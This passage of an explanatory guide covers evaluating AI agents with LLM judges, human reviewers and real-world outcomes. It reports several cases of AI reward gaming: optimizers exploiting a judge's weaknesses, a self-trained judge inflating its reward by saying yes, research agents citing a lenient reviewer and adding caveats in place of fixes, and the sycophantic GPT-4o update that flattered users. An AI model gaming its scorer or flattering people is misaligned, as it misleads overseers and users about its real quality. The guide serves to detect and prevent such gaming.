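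Human ratings drift too, because raters get tired, work faster, or hand the job to someone else. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators reduced a detailed set of criteria to a few overall impressions, and their standards shifted over three rounds. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrects for such shifts. People rated research ideas in two waves, both of which included control ideas. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the control ideas from that person's later ratings of AI-generated ideas. If a reviewer at the shop rates the new agent 0.6 points higher than the old one, but also rates a fixed set of old conversations 0.4 points higher than before, only 0.2 points of the gain remain after the correction.

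When the judge and the reviewers disagree, many teams tune the judge until they agree again. tianpan.co's *The Eval Rubric Pulled By Two Drift Vectors* calls this a trap. Suppose reviewers used to pass 70 percent of a set of replies and now pass 78 percent because they have come to like the agent's style. The team tunes the judge until it also passes 78 percent. Agreement now looks excellent and the score has risen by 8 points, but the replies haven't changed. If the team had left the judge alone, its disagreement with the reviewers could have revealed their drift. Tuning the judge may still be right, but the team needs a third reference that neither the judge nor the current reviewers can influence.

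### What tuning a judge achieves

Wahi spent six rounds trying to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The table shows how many of the 54 repositories the judge rated exactly the same as the reference, and its average error on the five-point scale.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
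| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

After four rounds of rewording the rubric, the judge's exact agreement was slightly lower. The sixth round left the rubric unchanged and only told the judge to write its reasons before its score. A language model produces text in order, so a judge that starts with a score of 4 goes on to justify it. Wahi concludes that a model may ignore the rubric's text but is constrained by the order of its output.

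*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents evidence that judges ignore rubric text. The researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion in 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8 percent of the pairs and Llama in 32.2 percent. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand.

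Wahi's six rounds are weaker evidence, since the whole table covers five repositories and each figure comes from one run. Even if the last change fixed five ratings and made none worse, a change with no effect would do that well by chance about once in 32 tries. The change takes no extra effort, though, so a team can test it on its own labels. Wahi also proposes a more elaborate judge, in which one model argues for the code, another argues against it, and fixed limits cap the score when there is a serious defect. This design is untested, and written limits of this kind did not help in rounds 3 and 5.

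An earlier attempt shows how a tuned judge can look better than it is. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 repositories until it matched the engineers' ratings on 80 percent of them, but the same prompt matched on only 51.9 percent of all 54. If it again matched 12 of those 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. Overfitting is the obvious explanation, but a model had labeled those 39, so the judge may also have lost points by disagreeing with that model.

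Rewording the rubric does work in some settings. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, tuned three LLM judges at Netflix that check the short messages telling viewers why they might like a title. Human raters had labeled about 900 messages and written a reason for every failure. In each round, a language model studied the judge's mistakes, including messages rejected for the wrong reason, and then rewrote the rubric.

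Kong and colleagues compared tuning with reasons to tuning on labels alone, using eight random splits of the data. Tuning with reasons made the judge better at catching bad messages on two of the three criteria, and the third had little room for improvement. On one of those two, tuning on labels alone made the judge worse in every round. The shop should have reviewers write down why a reply fails, because a judge tuned on labels alone can learn to give the right label for the wrong reason.

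A judge's agreement with people on the team's usual test set isn't enough to approve a new rubric. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) showed that rubric edits can preserve this agreement on a benchmark but still shift the judge's preferences on other material, and that models trained on the judge's verdicts learn the shifted preferences.

### A procedure for changing the rubric

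The shop can revise its rubric at fixed intervals and keep enough old material to see what each revision changed. The basic tool is an anchor set, perhaps 200 conversations whose human labels stay the same. It should include replies from several versions of the agent and from human staff, plus some difficult cases written by an expert, so that it doesn't reflect only one agent's habits. Neither the optimizer nor whoever tunes the judge should have access to it.

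1. Keep the rubric, the judge's model and its prompt unchanged for a set period, such as four weeks or one optimization run. Reviewers write down problems as they find them. If a problem is too serious to wait, end the period early instead of editing the rubric in the middle of it.
2. At the end, have the judge rescore the anchor set. Reviewers label a fresh random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, with a few anchor conversations mixed in unannounced.
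3. Find out why the judge and the reviewers disagree before editing anything. *RubricCraft* (2026) points out that the cause may be the information the judge received, not the judge or the rubric. A judge that can't see the order record will misjudge refunds under any wording.
4. Write a reason for each edit that names the policy or customer need behind it, and predict which anchor conversations will change. The edit should still make sense if the current agent had never written such a reply.
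5. Score the old and new agents under both the old and the new rubric.
6. Have a person approve the edit whose own results don't depend on the score, as with other changes to the scorer.
7. Store the old rubric with its judge model and prompt, so that the team can go back to it if fresh labels show that the new one makes more mistakes.

The written reason is the most useful part of this process when reviewers' taste has moved toward the agent's. Someone can check with customers whether "Customers with a late parcel need the carrier's phone number" is true. "Replies with a summary read better" may reflect only the reviewers' taste, unless somebody has asked the people who receive the replies.

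When the judge and reviewers disagree more than before on new conversations, the anchors help to identify who moved:

| Judge's scores on the anchors | Reviewers' new grades on the anchors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | Unchanged | The judge's model or prompt changed |
| Unchanged | Moved | The reviewers' standards changed |
| Moved | Moved | Somebody edited the shared guidelines, or tuned the judge to reviewers whose standards had changed |
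| Unchanged | Unchanged | The agent or its customers changed |

The last row includes the case of an optimizer that has learned what the judge lets through, which only the fresh labels can reveal.

To test how large an anchor set has to be, Li simulated a change of judge in a stream of 1,200 outputs. With 200 anchors, and one rescored for every five new outputs, the monitor detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection took about 500 outputs. With 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each task. A sparse anchor set can also lead the system to attribute a change in the judge to the product. When the judge became much harsher, the main quality monitor usually raised an alarm first, and the system made this error in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers.

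Most teams can skip the continuous monitor and rescore all 200 anchors at the end of each period. At the prices Li gives, that costs about 31 cents and requires no new labels. The team should still expect some false alarms. Running an ordinary 5 percent test after every rescored anchor raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the unchanged chatbot streams. Even one such test a month would raise a false alarm in nearly half of all years.

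The anchor labels can also become outdated. If the shop extends its return period from 14 to 30 days, some of the old labels become wrong, and a judge that follows the new policy will appear to have drifted. The team should then relabel those conversations and record the change like any other edit. It should also score the judge once against both the old and new labels, so that results from the two periods remain comparable.

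### Separating the agent's progress from the rubric's

Suppose the shop releases a new agent and a new rubric in the same month, and the dashboard rises from 70 to 82. The team scores both agents on the same test messages under both rubrics:

| | Old agent | New agent | Change due to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| New rubric | 76 | 82 | +6 |
| Change due to the rubric | +6 | +2 | |

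The team can attribute 10 points of the 12-point rise to the agent and 2 to the rubric, or 6 to each, depending on which change it counts first. Both splits are correct, so the team should report that the new agent scores 6 to 10 points higher than the old one.

The 6-point difference is more reliable than the 10-point one, unless the reviewers wrote the new rubric while admiring the new agent's replies. The optimizer worked against the old rubric, so the 10 points may include gains from exploiting its weaknesses, but it never received verdicts under the new rubric. The bottom row suggests that the new rubric didn't follow the new agent, because it raised the old agent's score more than the new agent's. This evidence is limited, since an agent with a score of 80 also has less room to gain. If the second row had been 70 and 88, someone should look for a new criterion that rewards one of the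 new agent's habits.

The same judge produced all four numbers, so they can't show whether the service improved. To find out, reviewers have to label a mix of replies from both agents without knowing the version, the rubric or the judge's verdict. About 140 labels per agent, or 23 hours of reading, give a margin of roughly 10 points on the difference. If reviewers passed 71 percent of the old agent's replies and 73 percent of the new one's, the result would be consistent with both a 10-point gain and no gain. A margin of 5 points would take about 570 labels per agent.

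It takes less work to show reviewers both agents' replies to the same message and ask which is better. Reviewers might choose the new agent's reply in 85 of 140 pairs. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time.

### Weekly review at Netflix

Kong and colleagues describe a working system with most of these parts. During online experiments, Netflix's judges assessed hundreds of thousands of distinct messages a week. Each week, human raters labeled a sample of about 300. The sample included fixed shares of messages that the judge had passed at once, passed after a revision, or rejected, and it gave extra weight to new titles. At least three raters labeled each message, and the majority label became the reference.

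The system then compares the judge with the individual raters. On each measure $M$, such as the share of bad messages caught, the judge's result $M(J)$ must satisfy

$$M(J)\ge \text{mean}(M(H))-2\,\text{sd}(M(H))$$

where $M(H)$ is the set of the raters' own results against the majority label. If the judge falls below this bar, software retunes the rubric on the enlarged set of labels. A person has to approve the new rubric before it goes live, and the old one stays available for rollback.

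The judge's passing score depends on how hard the sample is, so the judge isn't penalized for cases that people also find hard. But careless raters lower the passing score too. If three raters catch 95, 90 and 85 percent of the bad messages, the judge has to catch 80 percent. If they catch 95, 80 and 65 percent, it has to catch only 50 percent. A team that copies this rule should add a fixed minimum, or a poor judge may pass because the raters were careless.

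During a five-week test, the judges stayed above the threshold on every measure, so the automatic retuning never ran on the live system. Human raters still kept finding problems that the agreement figures did not reflect. Some messages compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultures, and others met every required criterion but sounded confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines and the team retunes the judges.

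Raters and judges both work from these guidelines, so one edit changes how both of them score. This keeps them consistent, but they would also go on agreeing if the edit were a mistake. The published description includes no fixed anchor set that could reveal such a mistake.

Having three raters review each of 300 conversations would take the shop 75 hours a week. Two reviewers who share 36 random conversations a week can run the same cycle more slowly, making a decision about the rubric every four weeks based on 144 conversations.

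### Letting software maintain the judge

A monthly rubric review will come weeks late if customers or the agent change just after the last one. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) describe software that tracks how far the judge's scores are from human ones, decides when to retune, chooses a method and some labeled cases, and rewrites the judge's prompt. They tested it on streams of 500 turns from online-shopping chats in German and English, with a sudden shift in the mix of scores after turn 214.

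Retuning helped the judge recover, though usually not to its earlier advantage. On one type of stream, with a Gemma model as the judge, two methods compared as follows with a prompt that nobody changed:

| | Before the shift | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rubric | 59% less error | 11% more error | 39% less error |
| Choosing examples for the prompt | 40% less | 40% less | 32% less |

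The rewritten rubric performed best until the shift, but right afterward it did worse than an untouched one, probably because it had specialized in the earlier cases. Releasing a new agent can cause the same problem, because its replies differ from the old agent's. The team therefore needs to recheck the most recently tuned rubric on the new agent before relying on it.

In an exploratory test with a GPT judge, rubric rewriting also had a lower overall error when retuning was triggered by an average error of 0.4 points over the last 20 turns than when it followed a fixed schedule (0.47 versus 0.53), but it required more frequent retuning. These experiments are small, with three runs per condition, and they assume an immediate and reliable human score for every turn. A team with that much human feedback would hardly need a judge, and a team whose reviewers drift would be automating the problem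 described by tianpan.co.

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer human labels because it trains a judge on its own scores. The judge explains its reasoning and rules on each criterion, then a copy of the same model grades that reasoning. In a first version, both the judge and the copy answered yes or no. The model learned to say yes more often, and its reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while its accuracy stayed at 73 percent. When the copy gave a grade from 0 to 4 instead, accuracy rose from 72 to 79 percent.

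Such training has to stop at some point, and the usual measure of agreement with people is a poor guide to when. Liu and colleagues track

$$V=\frac{A+2(1-e)}{3}$$

where $A$ is the judge's accuracy on difficult criteria from 100 prompts checked by people and $e$ is the average error of the copy's grades, as a fraction of the scale. For a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, $V$ peaked around step 130 of 200:

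| | Before training | At the peak of V | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria, checked by people | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Full set of criteria, same judging style | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench criteria | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

A team that watched only the first row would have trained to the end and kept a worse judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the general risk meta-evaluation drift, in which models that evaluate one another become more consistent while moving away from human judgment. The peak value of $V$ is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 0.69 to 0.80, but the peak fell at step 130 or 140 every time the prompts were resampled. The two other models in the study lost little after their best point.

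Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found a broader reason to let the scorer change. With a fixed evaluator, their search for better agents stalled once all the candidates looked equally good. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, therefore improves the evaluators too. It changes them only at checkpoints, which become less frequent during the run. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on fixed examples with known answers is higher than the old one's. The system then deletes every score the old evaluator gave. In a control run that kept those scores, the new evaluator hardly changed the ranking.

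On average, four automated reviewers accepted 38.8 percent of the research papers written by an agent developed with this method, compared with 21.8 percent for an agent developed against a fixed evaluator. The comparison included no human reviewers, and one of the four automated reviewers came from the same system. Results on mathematical proofs were mixed.

These programs can keep a judge close to a standard, but people have to supply it. PromptOps uses human scores, RECURSE uses fixed criteria and 100 checked prompts, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that their known answers limit what the evaluator can learn to measure. If the shop starts selling furniture, someone who knows the delivery terms still has to write the new criteria and label the first conversations about furniture that doesn't fit through a customer's door.

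## Checking scores against what happens in use

The judge and the human reviewers at the online shop grade the same conversations, which don't show what happened next. A customer may thank the agent, wait a week for a refund and then write again because the money never came. If the judge and the reviewers both passed the first conversation, comparing their verdicts will not reveal the mistake, so the team has to find out what the customer did afterward.

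### Choosing an outcome

A useful outcome matters to someone outside the team, and the scorer has no influence over it. For a support agent, it could be the share of customers who don't have to contact the shop again about the same problem within seven days. The team should fix the number of days and define "the same problem" before it sees any results, because otherwise it may choose the definition that favors the version it likes.

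Almost any outcome can improve without better work, so each one needs a companion:

| Outcome | How it can improve without better work | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer does not return within a week | Customers give up, or phone instead | Phone calls, payment disputes and later orders |
| The customer gives a good rating | The agent flatters people, or asks only happy customers for a rating | Order records of customers who gave no rating |
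| A maintainer merges the patch | Overloaded reviewers approve it without reading it | Reversions and follow-up fixes over the next few months |
| An expert accepts the work | The expert likes a familiar style or approach | A second expert who doesn't know who did the work |

Some conversations should count as neither successes nor failures. Someone who types "hello" and leaves will not return about the same problem, but the agent has not helped them. At Meta, Luo and Gao sort every conversation into one of seven end states, which separate invalid and unfinished conversations from failures.

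Activity is a poor measure of outcomes because it is the easiest thing for an AI system to increase. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Although 180 percent is the top of a range and demand also limits downloads, a company that counted code changes would have greatly overestimated its gains.

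### Code that passes tests and code that people merge

Software allows a direct comparison because automated tests and a human decision can both apply to the same piece of work. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, made the largest such comparison on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three open-source projects, where maintainers decide what goes into the project. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. Nobody told the maintainers which patches came from a model.

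The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so a merge decision is a noisy measure. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. On average, the test scores were 34.9 points higher than the merge scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap.

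Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests seldom made the opposite error of failing a valid patch. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

It is less clear whether progress on the tests overstates progress toward mergeable code. Merge scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be much smaller for current models. The models also had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review.

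A rejected patch can still save work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38 percent of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR's staff read 15 of the model's patches and considered none ready to merge. They estimated that the four patches that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, while the tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours.

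Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged patches by five coding agents and 5,044 human ones from the same projects. The agents' patches had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10 percent of human patches needed one, about 15 percent of the agents' patches would. A team that counted only merges would miss this difference. The agent that wrote a patch also wrote the fix in about 70 percent of cases, so much of the repair took people little time.

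Merge rates also depend on reviewers' attitudes and workload. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 19.4 percent would block a human's patch if they still had doubts about it, while 43.9 percent would block an AI's. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers usually gave no reason when they closed or flagged patches they considered AI slop, and that some of the reasons they did give amounted to "looks AI to me". Hiding the author from reviewers, as in METR's comparison, removes much of this problem.

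An agent's merge rate can also fall because reviewers have more work. The open-source database project Apache DataFusion had about 300 patches waiting for review in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, writes that the project could no longer give every contribution the attention it used to. An agent's merge rate there could therefore have fallen between June and October without the agent getting any worse. Lamb also still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. A maintainer who knows the users can catch this when the agent's own tests can't.

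### Research that experts accept

Open-ended research has no test suite. To measure how well an agent can do it, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

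The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems on their own, which most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected. Their judgment was much weaker. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned them after tests too small to be conclusive. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

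Each agent could also consult AI reviewers while it worked. One was a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance. Three were outside tools, and the most lenient recommended accepting some early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. When the other reviewers criticized the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design.

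The AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the experts but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. These two papers are not enough to tell how good the AI reviewers are, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but newer models have appeared since. Blind conference review would have its own problems. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones.

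More recent, secondhand evidence supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the models' results on checkable tasks kept improving.

### Whether a better score predicts a better outcome

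A team that records both the score and the outcome for every release can test whether they move together. Suppose the shop has these figures for six releases:

| Release | Change in the judge's score | Change in the share of customers who did not return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | +6 | +3 |
| 3 | +4 | +2 |
| 4 | +5 | 0 |
| 5 | +8 | −1 |
| 6 | +7 | +1 |

Over the first three releases, the score rose by 12 points and the outcome by 6. Over the next three, the score rose by 20 points and the outcome did not change. This would be hard to see in a chart of the two running totals, because both have risen since the start and their correlation is 0.71. The correlation between their changes from one release to the next is −0.33. A team should therefore compare changes, and compare recent ones separately, since the optimizer may have started to exploit the judge only in the later releases.

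Real figures would be much noisier. If 80 percent of customers do not return, the shop needs about 6,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 82 percent. With 1,000 conversations a week, split evenly between two versions, that takes 12 weeks. Detecting a rise to 85 percent would take about 900 conversations per version, or just under two weeks. A small team can therefore confirm large gains in use but will often have to accept small ones on weaker evidence.

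The outcome also takes time to appear. The shop has to wait a week to see who returns, and a software team may wait months to see which patches need fixing. Meanwhile, the optimizer can go through dozens of rounds. A team can leave the old version running for a small, random share of customers, so that the slow results still come from a fair comparison even if everyone else already has the new version.

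Customer ratings arrive sooner, but Luo and Gao reject them as a main measure because they can be sparse and come mostly from a small group of users. Suppose the shop satisfies 800 of 1,000 customers, and that 4 percent of satisfied customers and 12 percent of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The shop gets 32 good ratings and 24 bad ones, or 57 percent good. If a new version of the agent learns to ask for a rating whenever a customer says thank you, twice as many satisfied customers may leave one. That would raise the share of good ratings to 73 percent, even though the service hasn't changed.

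Comparing one month with the next can also mislead, because the season, the products and the customers all change. Random assignment solves this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up the same model-training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight.

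Even a randomized experiment can fail if people refuse to take part. METR had tried to measure how much faster developers work with AI than without it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who took part probably gained less from AI than those who declined, so the measured benefit was probably too low. Comparing two versions of an AI system avoids this problem because every participant gets to use AI.

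### Live experiments at Netflix and Nubank

Kong and colleagues report that Netflix ran a five-week test on tens of millions of members, in which one group saw recommendation messages that had passed the judges and the other saw no messages. With messages, viewing shifted by 0.2 percent toward titles members had not watched before, and the number of sessions in which people found something to play rose by 0.3 percent. Both gains were statistically significant. Kong and colleagues ran the experiment because a judge's agreement with human raters can't show that the messages help anyone.

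The experiment is evidence that the messages worked, but it gives little evidence that the judges helped, because unfiltered messages might have done just as well. To find out, Netflix would have needed a third group that saw unfiltered messages, which would have meant showing some members messages that the judges considered bad. Even that would not show whether a judge's higher scores bring better results, which is the assumption behind optimizing for those scores.

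Gupta and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They found that Nubank customers were happier with the versions of the card agent to which the judge gave better scores. Such a pattern is more convincing when there are more versions, because the judge and the customers would put three versions in the same order by chance one time in six, but five versions only one time in 120.

Nubank dropped some versions because of the judge's scores, and customers never saw them, so nobody knows whether customers would have disliked them too. A team can check this with little effort by occasionally giving a few customers a harmless version that scored low. The check is worthwhile because live results don't always confirm a judge's ranking, and they reversed it for Stoianov and colleagues' referral agent.

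### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also ran live tests, but within days of release it had to withdraw an update that had done well in them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

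OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains that OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals and that for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

The ratings had seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The posts include no experiment that separates the effects of these changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

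Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, including most of those on the model's behavior, but none of the tests it required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the check relied partly on the kind of signal used to train the model.

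OpenAI also had experienced staff talk with the model at length. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. The company had to choose between these impressions and its good test results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

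OpenAI then promised several changes:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and some volunteers may try a model before its release.
- The company gives more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback.
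- Release notes describe known limitations, even for small updates.

A model can learn to game human feedback just as it can any other scorer. Every thumbs-up came from a person, but the training algorithm reinforced whatever earned one. The shop would run the same risk if it trained its agent on customer ratings and then used those ratings to decide whether the agent had improved.

The other lesson is that qualitative review does little to protect users if it can't stop a release. The expert testers gave the only warning before the release, and it had no effect because nobody was obliged to act on it.

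The posts don't include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so they don't show that every uneasy feeling should cancel a release. Suppose one release in 20 is harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 90 percent of harmful releases and 30 percent of harmless ones. Only about one warning in seven would then be right. That rate is too low to justify canceling a release after every warning, but high enough to justify a short delay. The shop could let any reviewer hold a release for two days by pointing to three worrying conversations. The team would spend those days looking for more of the same, and someone whose results don't depend on the score would decide whether to go ahead.

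### When the outcomes are proxies too

All of these outcomes are proxies. A customer who stays away may have given up, a merged patch may need repairs, and a satisfied user may only have been flattered. A skeptic could say that checking a judge against outcomes only swaps one flawed number for another, and that Goodhart's law will apply to the new one as soon as somebody optimizes for it.

A bad release is less likely to pass several independent checks than to pass one. If it has a 20 percent chance of passing each of three checks, and the checks fail for unrelated reasons, it will pass all three only 0.8 percent of the time. If all three depend on how pleased customers feel right after a conversation, the chance is close to 20 percent. The ratings and side-by-side preferences in OpenAI's A/B tests share this kind of dependence, since both reflect what users like at the moment they read a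 response.

The shop should therefore choose measures with different weaknesses. It could use the refund records, the share of customers who write again within a week, and labels from reviewers who know the policy but not the judge's verdict. Flattery would not change the refund records. An agent that refunded everyone would do well on the records and probably on repeat messages, but the reviewers would fail it. A careless reviewer might pass an agent that wrote polished refusals, but many of its customers would write again.

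A team that requires a release to pass every check will block some good releases. If a good release has a 90 percent chance of passing each of three independent checks, the team will block about 27 percent of its good releases. The measures are more useful if a disagreement between them leads somebody to investigate. If the judge's score rises by 8 points but the number of returning customers stays the same, someone should read the returning customers' conversations.
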